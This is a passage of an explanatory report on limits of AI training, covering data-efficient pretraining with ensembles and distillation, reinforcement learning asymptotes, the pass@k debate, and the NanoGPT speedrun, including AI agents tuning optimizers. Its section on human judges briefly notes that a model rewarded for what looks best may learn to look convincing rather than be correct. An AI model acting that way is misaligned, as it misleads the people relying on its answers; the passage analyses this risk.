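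They had tuned those models to do well individually. When they doubled the number of passes and halved the weight decay, a single model's loss rose from 3.57 to 3.71 because it overfitted more, but the ensemble's asymptote fell to 3.27. Following a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, they argue that each model learns different useful features of the text, so an ensemble can improve even when its individual models get worse.

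Finally, the joint recipe lets both the size and the number of models grow, which gives a fitted asymptote of 3.17.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | What grows without limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing, since more passes or parameters make it worse | 3.75, measured |
| Strong weight decay | Size of one model | 3.43, fitted |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | Number of models | 3.34, fitted |
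| The same ensemble, retuned | Number of models | 3.27, fitted |
| Joint recipe | Size and number of models | 3.17, fitted |

The standard recipe would need an estimated 2.29 times as much data to match the asymptote of 3.43, and 5.17 times as much to match 3.17. These estimates involve extrapolation, but an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models gave a 3.75-fold data saving.

The clearest evidence comes from distillation, training a student model on the output of a teacher. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models had a loss of 3.32. Kim and colleagues generated text with its members, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best model of that size trained directly. This was below 3.43, the asymptote fitted to ever larger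 models, even though the student had the same architecture and no additional human text. The limit of 3.43 was therefore due to the training recipe rather than the data or the architecture.

A teacher no larger than its student also helped. One such teacher, with a loss of 3.71, produced a student with a loss of 3.44. When the researchers left the original text out of the mixture, the student's loss was 4.07, much worse than the teacher's.

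### How far to trust the lower asymptotes

Kim and colleagues repeated the fit for single models with three random seeds, and the asymptotes differed by at most 0.02, much less than the gap between 3.43 and 3.34. For ensembles, a curve fitted to results with up to four models was nearly the same as one fitted to results with up to eight.

The researchers didn't test the 3.17 estimate in this way, and it is less certain. To get it, they estimated the asymptote of a growing ensemble at each of four model sizes, then fitted another curve to those four estimates. A curve with three adjustable constants will usually pass close to four points, so a good fit is weak evidence that the extrapolation is right. They advise readers to treat the asymptotes as rough estimates.

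All of these asymptotes are for a fixed 200 million tokens, so they correspond to $E$ plus the data term in the Chinchilla law. Getting below one of them doesn't show that $E$ itself can fall. Kim and colleagues also ran their recipes on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted curves across the four amounts of data. The curves for the standard recipe, the recipe with strong weight decay and the joint recipe level off at similar losses, between 1.89 and 1.96, so the recipes might all reach the same floor with unlimited text. If so, the joint recipe improves only efficiency, and would need about a fifth as much data at every scale.

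The lower losses led to better answers. The best ensemble scored about nine points higher on average than the best standard model on three easy tests of science and everyday physical knowledge. The researchers ran these tests only after choosing their training recipes.

They also further trained Llama 3.2 3B, an existing 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But about half of the gain on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes, which raised a single model's average from 30.6% to 35.8%. The run on 73 billion tokens used the original, larger batches, so the saving might be smaller if that run were better tuned.

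### Slowrun and q0

Slowrun, a challenge hosted by the company Q Labs, turned this problem into a public benchmark. It fixes the data at 100 million tokens of web text and, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), leaves compute essentially unlimited. Speed records in AI training, by contrast, reward whoever reaches a fixed score fastest.

In *q0* (2026), Mandal, Berman and colleagues, from Q Labs and Princeton University, report results with a model of 1.8 billion parameters. Their baseline was an ensemble of eight such models, each trained for 32 passes. It reached about 10-fold data efficiency, which means that nanochat, the reference recipe, would need around a billion tokens to match it. Their own method, q0, gets more out of each training run in three steps:

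1. They raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, in cycles of two passes. At the end of each cycle they save a copy of the model, so a single run produces dozens of ensemble members.
2. After a few cycles, they train the model partly on the predictions of the last saved copy, so that later copies tend to be better.
3. They use a small set of text kept out of training to decide how much each copy should count in the average.

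With the same total of 256 passes, q0 lowered the loss from 3.048 to 3.003 and reached about 12-fold data efficiency. Training for 960 passes, nearly four times as many, lowered the loss by another 0.016 nats, to 2.987, and raised data efficiency to about 12.9-fold. The extra passes also raised average accuracy on the three tests that Kim and colleagues used from 65.7% to 66.0%, although accuracy on one of them fell by half a point. Both changes in accuracy are too small to distinguish from noise.

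The 12.9-fold figure is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because Nanochat is a different starting point from their tuned standard recipe, and a larger gain can be a smaller achievement if the baseline is weaker. But the 12.9-fold result is more solid in one respect, because Mandal and colleagues measured their losses on trained ensembles instead of extrapolating to infinite ones.

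The method takes a lot of compute at inference as well as in training. The best ensemble at 256 passes has 128 copies, totaling about 230 billion parameters, and every copy has to run for each token. An ensemble of 16 copies does almost as well.

### Running out of text

These methods matter because compute is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples each year. Under the Chinchilla law, four times the compute is best used with about twice the tokens, so the demand for text would about double every year.

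Repeating text meets some of this demand. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites a 2023 study in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but the gains fell off quickly after that. A factor of four covers about two years of annual doubling. A further fivefold saving, if it held at large scale, would cover a little more than two additional years.

Developers run out of the best text first. In 2022, Chinchilla's developers trained it on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but used only about a fifth of their news articles. Four years later, Mandal and colleagues report that leading models have consumed a substantial fraction of the available high-quality text and that training on the same text several times is becoming standard. Kim and colleagues note that developers of the strongest open models also train on text rephrased by other models. The stock of text clearly limits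 training that uses each document only once, but pretraining as a whole seems able to continue past that limit if developers use more compute to learn more from each document.

### Whether the savings hold at frontier scale

Chinchilla trained on 14,000 times as many tokens as Slowrun allows, and 7,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. Even their largest test used only 1.6 billion tokens, nearly 900 times fewer than Chinchilla. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses up to 30 billion fresh tokens in its experiments with repeated and paraphrased text, but its largest model has only 600 million parameters. The prediction of a constant fivefold saving therefore relies on extending curves fitted to four points far beyond the tested range, and Mlodozeniec and Frei's results show that curves that fit equally well can diverge widely when extended.

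Compute is another obstacle. Kim and colleagues' largest models had seven parameters for every token of data, whereas Chinchilla had one for every 20 tokens. They were also trained on the same data eight times. With the same ratio and number of passes, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have about 10 trillion parameters and need over 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, and an ensemble needs several such models. Even if compute quadruples every year, it takes five years to grow 1,000-fold. Smaller models and distillation would reduce the compute needed, but nobody has shown by how much at that scale.

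Developers also often train models that are small relative to their training data, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues mention ratios of up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Such a model is unlikely to overfit, so strong weight decay would probably do little for it. Its developers could still distil it from a larger teacher, and a better recipe for scarce data would matter for training that teacher.

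## Limits found in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers instead of for predicting text. Researchers have fitted asymptotes to performance in this stage too, and better training recipes have moved them, as they did in pretraining. Because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, a further question is whether it gives the model new abilities or only brings out existing ones.

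### Learning from checkable answers

The simplest version uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. A common method, GRPO, works roughly as follows.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
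3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. The optimizer makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to other problems.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns only from problems that it solves in some attempts but not all.

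### A curve that levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study of how this kind of training improves with compute. It took over 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training. The researchers described the share of right answers after an amount of compute $C$ with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

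$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the asymptote. $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper. Changing $B$ or $C_{mid}$ affects how quickly a recipe approaches its asymptote, but not the asymptote itself.

Suppose two recipes both start at 20%, with $B = 2$. The fast recipe's curve rises steeply early on, reaches half its gain at 1,000 GPU-hours, and flattens out at 50%. The slow recipe's curve barely rises at first, reaches half its gain at 4,000 GPU-hours, and flattens out at 65%.

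| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 23% |
| 4,000 | 48% | 43% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 62% |
| 64,000 | 50% | 65% |

The curves cross at about 5,400 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the recipes at 4,000 would choose the wrong one for a long run, and might also conclude that reinforcement learning stops working at about 50%.

Khatri and colleagues tested the sigmoid on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, which gave an asymptote of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. The fitted $B$ was 1.7, so each doubling of compute well beyond the midpoint removes about 70% of the remaining distance to the asymptote. In the Chinchilla law, removing half of the remaining distance takes 50 to 90 times the compute. Although the sigmoid describes accuracy and the Chinchilla law describes loss, the difference suggests that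 a long reinforcement learning run can come much closer to its asymptote than a pretraining run does.

The test was less demanding than the number of GPU-hours suggests, because it extended the curve by only a factor of two. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. When the researchers fitted a power law, the usual choice in pretraining, to the same run, they got an asymptote of 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours. They reasonably reject both values because the run visibly levelled off near 0.65. But a shorter run may not have started to level off, and then the estimated asymptote depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

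### What moves the asymptote

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, most changes to the recipe, such as different ways of averaging the loss or scaling the rewards, mainly affected efficiency. The type of loss (the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates) and numerical precision each had a large effect on the asymptote when the researchers changed them one at a time.

Numerical precision matters because developers run two copies of the model, one that writes attempts and one that learns from them. The copies use different software, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the training formula depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Computing the final layer with 32-bit numbers makes the copies agree more closely. This fix raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61, so rounding errors had lowered the apparent limit of reinforcement learning by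 nine points.

The figures 0.52 and 0.61 were extrapolated from fairly short runs, because the baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The effect also depended on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers combined all their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, no reversal moved the asymptote by more than about 0.02, the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. Better choices elsewhere in the recipe seem to have made up for the lower precision.

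Several changes outside the formula also raised the asymptote. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but gave a higher final score, and so did larger batches of problems. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

The asymptote $A$ therefore applies to what the researchers call a "fixed model and training data". The value 0.645 is the predicted long-run score of one recipe, applied to one pretrained model, on 1,000 problems from one collection. The same model would have a higher $A$ on an easier collection. The number does not indicate whether the model would end up above or below people, or what another pretrained model could reach.

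### The pass@k test

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives models no new ability to reason. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts.

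A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will usually fail it on an ordinary test, but it can already produce a solution. Training that makes the solution more frequent therefore doesn't add an ability in their sense. If training did add abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even with many attempts, and stay ahead when the number of attempts, $k$, is large.

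Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models were better at $k = 1$, but base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at $k = 128$. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

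A two-problem test shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

The researchers also found that the base model already gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested.

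If they are right, the base model, which learned from human text, limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. That limit would still leave a lot of room for improvement. With six training algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A method that only made the model reliably find solutions it can already produce could therefore more than halve the remaining failures in some of these tests.

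### What the test can miss

A model can reach a correct answer by guessing. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems in a school mathematics set and for five of six in the AIME set, with one more too ambiguous to count. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where an answer has to pass many tests.

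The choice of $k$ is a more basic difficulty. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce every correct solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Pass@256 therefore measures what a model can find within 256 attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in three, users can get a solution that the base model couldn't have given them in practice.

The average can also fall while the model learns to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that one success in eight attempts already suggests the model is almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike, so that the model loses rare solutions to other problems. In their main experiment,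 training from the 5th to the 20th pass over the data raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also followed individual problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model with a success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Their second experiment is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, so the gain presumably came from giving wrong answers a reward of −1, which makes the failed attempts less likely and leaves more probability for other answers.

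Later theoretical work also explains the fall in pass@k by how training redistributes success. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes that a base model overtaking a trained one doesn't reveal an absolute ceiling on the base model's abilities. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses, problem by problem, how much pass@k falls when pass@1 rises. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when the model's most common answer is right and hurts when the model gives the right answer only rarely. The paper's experiments cover only one model family and two mathematics tests.

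### Longer training and combined skills

ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, is the main experimental reply to Yue and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using several measures to keep its answers varied. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies that the base model lacked and rivalled larger models on some tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports more mixed results, with the range of solvable problems continuing to grow on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but levelling off on others. This is evidence that training can extend the range in some cases, but not that longer training always will.

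Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how training could add an ability by making existing skills more reliable. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If errors are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$, or about once in 400 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the probability rises to $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, or about one in six. The calculation is the same as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors, except that here training makes the errors rarer.

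In one study, models from three families trained only on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, which they could not have seen in pretraining. They were then tested on problems with two to five operations. After training, the models reliably solved some problems that they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the individual steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Some skills also got worse, because the training maximizes the average reward and can improve performance on one kind of problem at the expense of another.

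Whether this counts as a new ability depends on $k$, the number of attempts allowed. At a success rate of 0.24%, the base model would have a 92% chance of solving the five-step problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' standard it already had the ability. The distinction matters less for longer problems. With 20 steps, the base model would need about 29 billion attempts on average and the trained one about 1,250, so nobody could use the base model to solve such a problem, even if it could in principle produce a solution.

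A difficulty remains for problems that the model never solves during training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a curriculum to get past it, in three rounds of three steps each:

1. They sampled up to 256 attempts at every problem to find out which ones the model solved easily, rarely or never.
2. They chose 20 problems near the edge of what the model could solve, had a stronger model write solutions to them, and trained the model briefly on those solutions.
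3. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems with suitable difficulty.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a curriculum that included solutions from a stronger teacher raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the starting model's pass@256 isn't a fixed limit on what later training can reach. But Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can add abilities, so the use of a teacher makes the gain weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do alone.

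Self-play in games avoids the problem of every attempt failing. When a program plays against itself, one side usually wins, however badly both play, so AlphaGo Zero could learn Go starting from random moves. A language model trying to prove a hard theorem has no equally matched opponent, so it may never receive a reward.

### A few borrowed tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the differences that make a model better after reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a version they had trained this way. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%.

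They then had the base model write the answers with occasional help from the trained model. The base model continued as usual unless the two models' most likely choices for the next token differed, in which case the software used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.44%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

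| How the answers were written | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models differed | 14.74% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they differed | 18.44% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% |

A single opening word thus recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model nearly always started its answers with "Alright", and that word probably led the base model to write longer, more careful solutions. Elicitation can explain this part of the gain well, since the word contains no mathematics.

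The rest is harder to classify. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, so it could already do most of the work. But answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the other 4% is about 250 choices per answer. A chess player given a grandmaster's move once every 25 moves would play better, even if they couldn't have found those moves alone. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that strengthens the base model's existing preferences, and it gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The trained model had therefore learned some preferences that differed from the base model's, which mattered at a small number of points.

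The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the gain at $k = 1$ therefore does not require the loss at large $k$. However, the mixture has to run both models for every token.

### How pretraining affects the asymptote

If reinforcement learning depends on what the model already does, its asymptote should be higher for a better pretrained model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models on human games from Lichess, trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move of its solution was correct.

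Asymptotes were fitted for ten runs of a 20-million-parameter model, each starting from a different amount of pretraining. They ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, even though the runs used the same architecture and reinforcement learning method. Runs with lower pretraining loss tended to have higher asymptotes, and a linear fit based on that loss accounted for 90% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.90$).

Ten runs of one small model are limited evidence. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.73, so pretraining loss separated good starting points from bad ones more reliably than it ranked similar ones. The researchers couldn't estimate asymptotes for larger models because that would have needed about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run. However, across 36 runs with four model sizes, pretraining loss predicted the score after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. A billion-parameter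 language model showed the same pattern in mathematics.

These results make it hard to assign a limit to reinforcement learning alone. If a run levels off, better pretraining may raise the asymptote, as the precision fix and the larger models did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Pretraining loss has a floor of its own, so the relation doesn't imply unlimited improvement, but the fits don't indicate that the resulting limit is near human level.

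Shen and colleagues also found support for both sides of the dispute about new abilities. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Although 256 attempts would almost certainly include a move with a probability just below 5%, they may not include a complete solution if the puzzle requires several unlikely moves in a row.

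### When people judge the answers

All these experiments used a program as the judge. For essays, medical advice or research plans, developers often rely on human ratings or on a model trained to predict them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that improvements on such tasks can reflect one particular judge's preferences. Model judges can also respond to superficial features of an answer. Programs make mistakes too, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form, but developers can usually fix a faulty check once they find it.

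A model can become more accurate than the raters whose judgments it is trained on. Suppose raters compare a right answer with a wrong one and prefer the right one 60% of the time. Over many comparisons, right answers earn an average reward of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, so training keeps making right answers more likely. The model could end up right nearly every time, even though 40% of the ratings are wrong.

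Now suppose a wrong answer is so persuasive that raters prefer it 55% of the time. The same training leads the model to give the wrong answer nearly every time, and collecting more ratings only makes this more certain. The raters' skill becomes the limit when they can no longer pick the better answer more often than chance. As with the chess models that imitated weak players, errors cancel out only when different people make different ones.

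This limit can be well above the judges' own ability because, as Cunningham argued, people can often recognize good work more easily than they can produce it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, and a mathematician may be able to follow a proof she could never have found.

For other tasks, checking the work is at least as hard as doing it. A programmer can write a working login page in an afternoon, but to be sure it has no security holes, a reviewer must rule out every possible attack. A doctor may not be able to tell which of two treatment plans is better until patients have followed them for years. If developers reward whatever looks best to human judges on such tasks, the model's real performance may stop improving near human level, or get worse as the model learns to look convincing.

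Waiting for the outcome, as Silver and Sutton propose, would remove the judge's error in the medical case, but each reward would take years to arrive. Developers can also give the judges more time, software tools or help from another model, which raises the level of performance they can judge reliably. But training requires many judgments. Khatri and colleagues' standard recipe used 768 attempts for each training step, so 1,000 steps would require 768,000 judgments. At five minutes each, that would take a person 64,000 hours, or about 32 years of full-time work. The labor required may therefore limit training before the judges' skill does, even on tasks where a patient expert could recognize a superhuman answer.

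## What a run of small improvements shows about the distance to a limit

Some of the changes that moved fitted asymptotes were tiny. Kim and colleagues raised one setting, the weight decay, and Khatri and colleagues computed a single layer with more precise numbers. When people keep finding improvements like these, it is tempting to infer that AI training must be far from its limits. The argument goes roughly like this:

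1. People keep finding ways to train models better.
2. Many of these improvements are cheap, or look obvious afterwards.
3. Near a limit, cheap improvements would have run out.
4. So current practice is a long way from the limit.

The conclusion may well be true, but a run of small improvements is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Most of the improvements people cite save compute, which isn't the same as raising a system's final score. The pace of improvement also depends on much more than the distance to the limit.

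### Cheaper training and better final scores

An efficiency gain shows that the old recipe wasted compute, but it doesn't by itself lower the floor that the loss approaches. It brings the loss closer to that floor for a given compute budget. According to the fits to the Chinchilla data, halving a model's distance to the floor takes 50 to 90 times the compute, so a recipe that was 31 times as efficient at every scale would remove 41% to 46% of the distance with the same compute. That matters a great deal if cost is the main constraint, but it doesn't help determine where the floor lies.

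### What a steady rate of gains leaves open

A record proves that the limit is at least as good as the record, but not how much better it is. Suppose two competitions for the fastest training run both start at 45 minutes. The fastest possible time is 60 seconds in one competition and one second in the other. In both, contributors halve the gap between the record and the limit every two months.

| Time since the start | Record if the limit is 60 seconds | Record if the limit is 1 second |
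|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 720 seconds | 676 seconds |
| 8 months | 225 seconds | 170 seconds |
| 16 months | 70 seconds | 12 seconds |

After four months the records differ by only 6%, although the limits differ by a factor of 60. A limit visibly shrinks the gains only once the record is within a few multiples of it. Gains can also shrink for other reasons, such as contributors losing interest, one way of searching for ideas being exhausted, or the remaining gains being too small to measure reliably. A real competition provides examples of all of these.

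### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of small improvements to language model training comes from a contest that Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) describe in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, falls to 3.28, and the fastest run wins. They may change almost anything except the stream of training and test tokens. The starting point, Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small (2019), took 45 minutes.

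In April 2026, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis of the contest's history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR's analyst, with help from an AI model, rated the depth of the idea behind each record. Upgrading a software library or changing a setting counted as shallow, and adapting a known technique in a way that takes expertise counted as moderate. Record 12, for example, was 30% faster than the previous record, mainly because it switched to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently.

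Shallow and moderate ideas together gave a speedup of about 21-fold. Because speedups multiply, the deeper ideas together contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5. One AI system, Station, found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. The original recipe seems to have been full of waste, much of which was easy to remove once somebody found it.

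The implications for the best current practice are less clear. METR also classified the ideas by origin. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6-fold. Most of the first 20 records came from applying existing research. So much of the 31-fold gain reflects the gap between a plain reproduction of a 2019 model and the published methods of 2024, and a developer who already used those methods would have gained much less. The 1.6-fold gain from inventions is better evidence of room to improve on existing practice. Muon, a new optimizer that cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, accounts for about half of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

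The contest also can't show that models are getting better, because every record stops at the same loss. The trained model is about as good as GPT-2 Small, which writes far worse than most adults. Reaching that level in a minute instead of 45 isn't by itself evidence of whether larger models will level off near human ability.

### Whether the gains slowed

In the first eight months, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 2.93, a 15.3-fold speedup. After a change in the timing rules, the same code took 3.00 minutes, and over the next fourteen months contestants cut this to 1.43, a further 2.1-fold speedup. The average monthly gain in speed fell from 41% to 5%, and the average gain per record from about 15% to 1.3%. From these two periods alone, one might conclude that the limit was not far below a minute.

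Dividing the records into shorter periods gives a different impression. Jordan and colleagues' dated list covers records up to October 2025, METR gives the time for March 2026, and Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, gives 39.9 seconds as the record before his own attempt in late October.

| Period | Record time | Speedup | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 45 to 2.93 minutes | 15.3-fold | 41% |
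| Late January to 12 July 2025 | 3.01 to 2.97 minutes | 1.02-fold | 0.3% |
| 13 July to 24 October 2025 | 2.97 to 2.35 minutes | 1.26-fold | 7% |
| Late October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 minutes | 1.6-fold | 10% |
| March to October 2026 | 86 to 40 seconds | 2.2-fold | 11% |

The second row starts from 3.01 minutes because Jordan timed the January code again in May with newer software. Nobody set a record for almost four months after 26 January 2025. There was no limit at three minutes, although one would have produced the same pattern. The record started to fall again in July, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post from later that year, notes that many of the new ideas had not appeared outside the contest. One contributor set nine of the seventeen records between 13 July and 24 October. The stall therefore probably had more to do with who was working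 on the problem than with how much improvement remained.

Brunborg reports a much larger jump, from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. His method looks up n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, and gives the model hints based on what it finds. He says this is a bigger improvement than all those since the start of 2025 combined, which is correct when measured as a ratio, since the earlier records gave a 5.4-fold speedup and his gives 6.0-fold. The result comes from his own announcement, and it may matter less than the number suggests. The lookup presumably supplies easy predictions that a small network would otherwise spend much of its short training learning, whereas a large model that trains for months learns those patterns anyway. Still, a recipe that looked thoroughly optimized after more than two years of steady searching may have had room for a sixfold speedup.

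### When the measurement gets in the way

As gains shrink, they become harder to tell from noise. The rules require contestants to show statistically that their runs reach 3.28 on average, but Jordan waived this for changes that only made the software faster. A contributor's tests later indicated that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had reached 3.281. Three of these four records were less than 1% faster than the one before. Jordan let them stand because he thought one of his own changes had caused the problem and that reversing it would easily fix the records.

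Fixed overheads are a further difficulty. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) points out that the measured time includes some preparation and data loading, which take up a growing share of the total as runs get shorter. Times in a contest like this could stop falling because of data loading, even if the learning method could still improve a lot. He recommends counting arithmetic operations and training tokens instead of measuring time.

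### What the improvements cost

A list of records contains only the ideas that worked, a survivorship bias that METR includes among its caveats. For a later study, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at the assumed wage. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR considers the figure very uncertain. If it held throughout the later fourteen months, the 2.1-fold speedup in that period would have taken around 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work.

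So these improvements cost little to copy but more to find. They still cost little compared with training a large model, which is why premise 2 holds in a weaker form. But how often people find improvements depends on how many hours they spend looking, which a list of successes doesn't include.

AI agents make it possible to see more of the failures. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect let two coding agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Opus 4.7, work for two weeks on a separate track of the contest. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer and related settings, not the model, data or architecture, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

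The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods people had published, but they made no progress when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. They also tended to keep adding components without checking whether the old ones still helped. Removing and retuning some of the components saved about 20 steps.

If 10,000 runs improve the record by only 2%, one might suspect that the limit is just below 2,930 steps. It wasn't. By August, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* was comparing 153 runs by 18 models with a newer human record. The best run, by Fable 5, took 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and that record. Together with the figures for the other models, this puts the human record at about 2,600 steps, 13% below where it had been in May. The agents in May had exhausted what they could get from tuning and recombining the ideas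 available to them, and people then went further with new ones. (Some of those people may have used agents too.)

### Whether small-scale gains carry over

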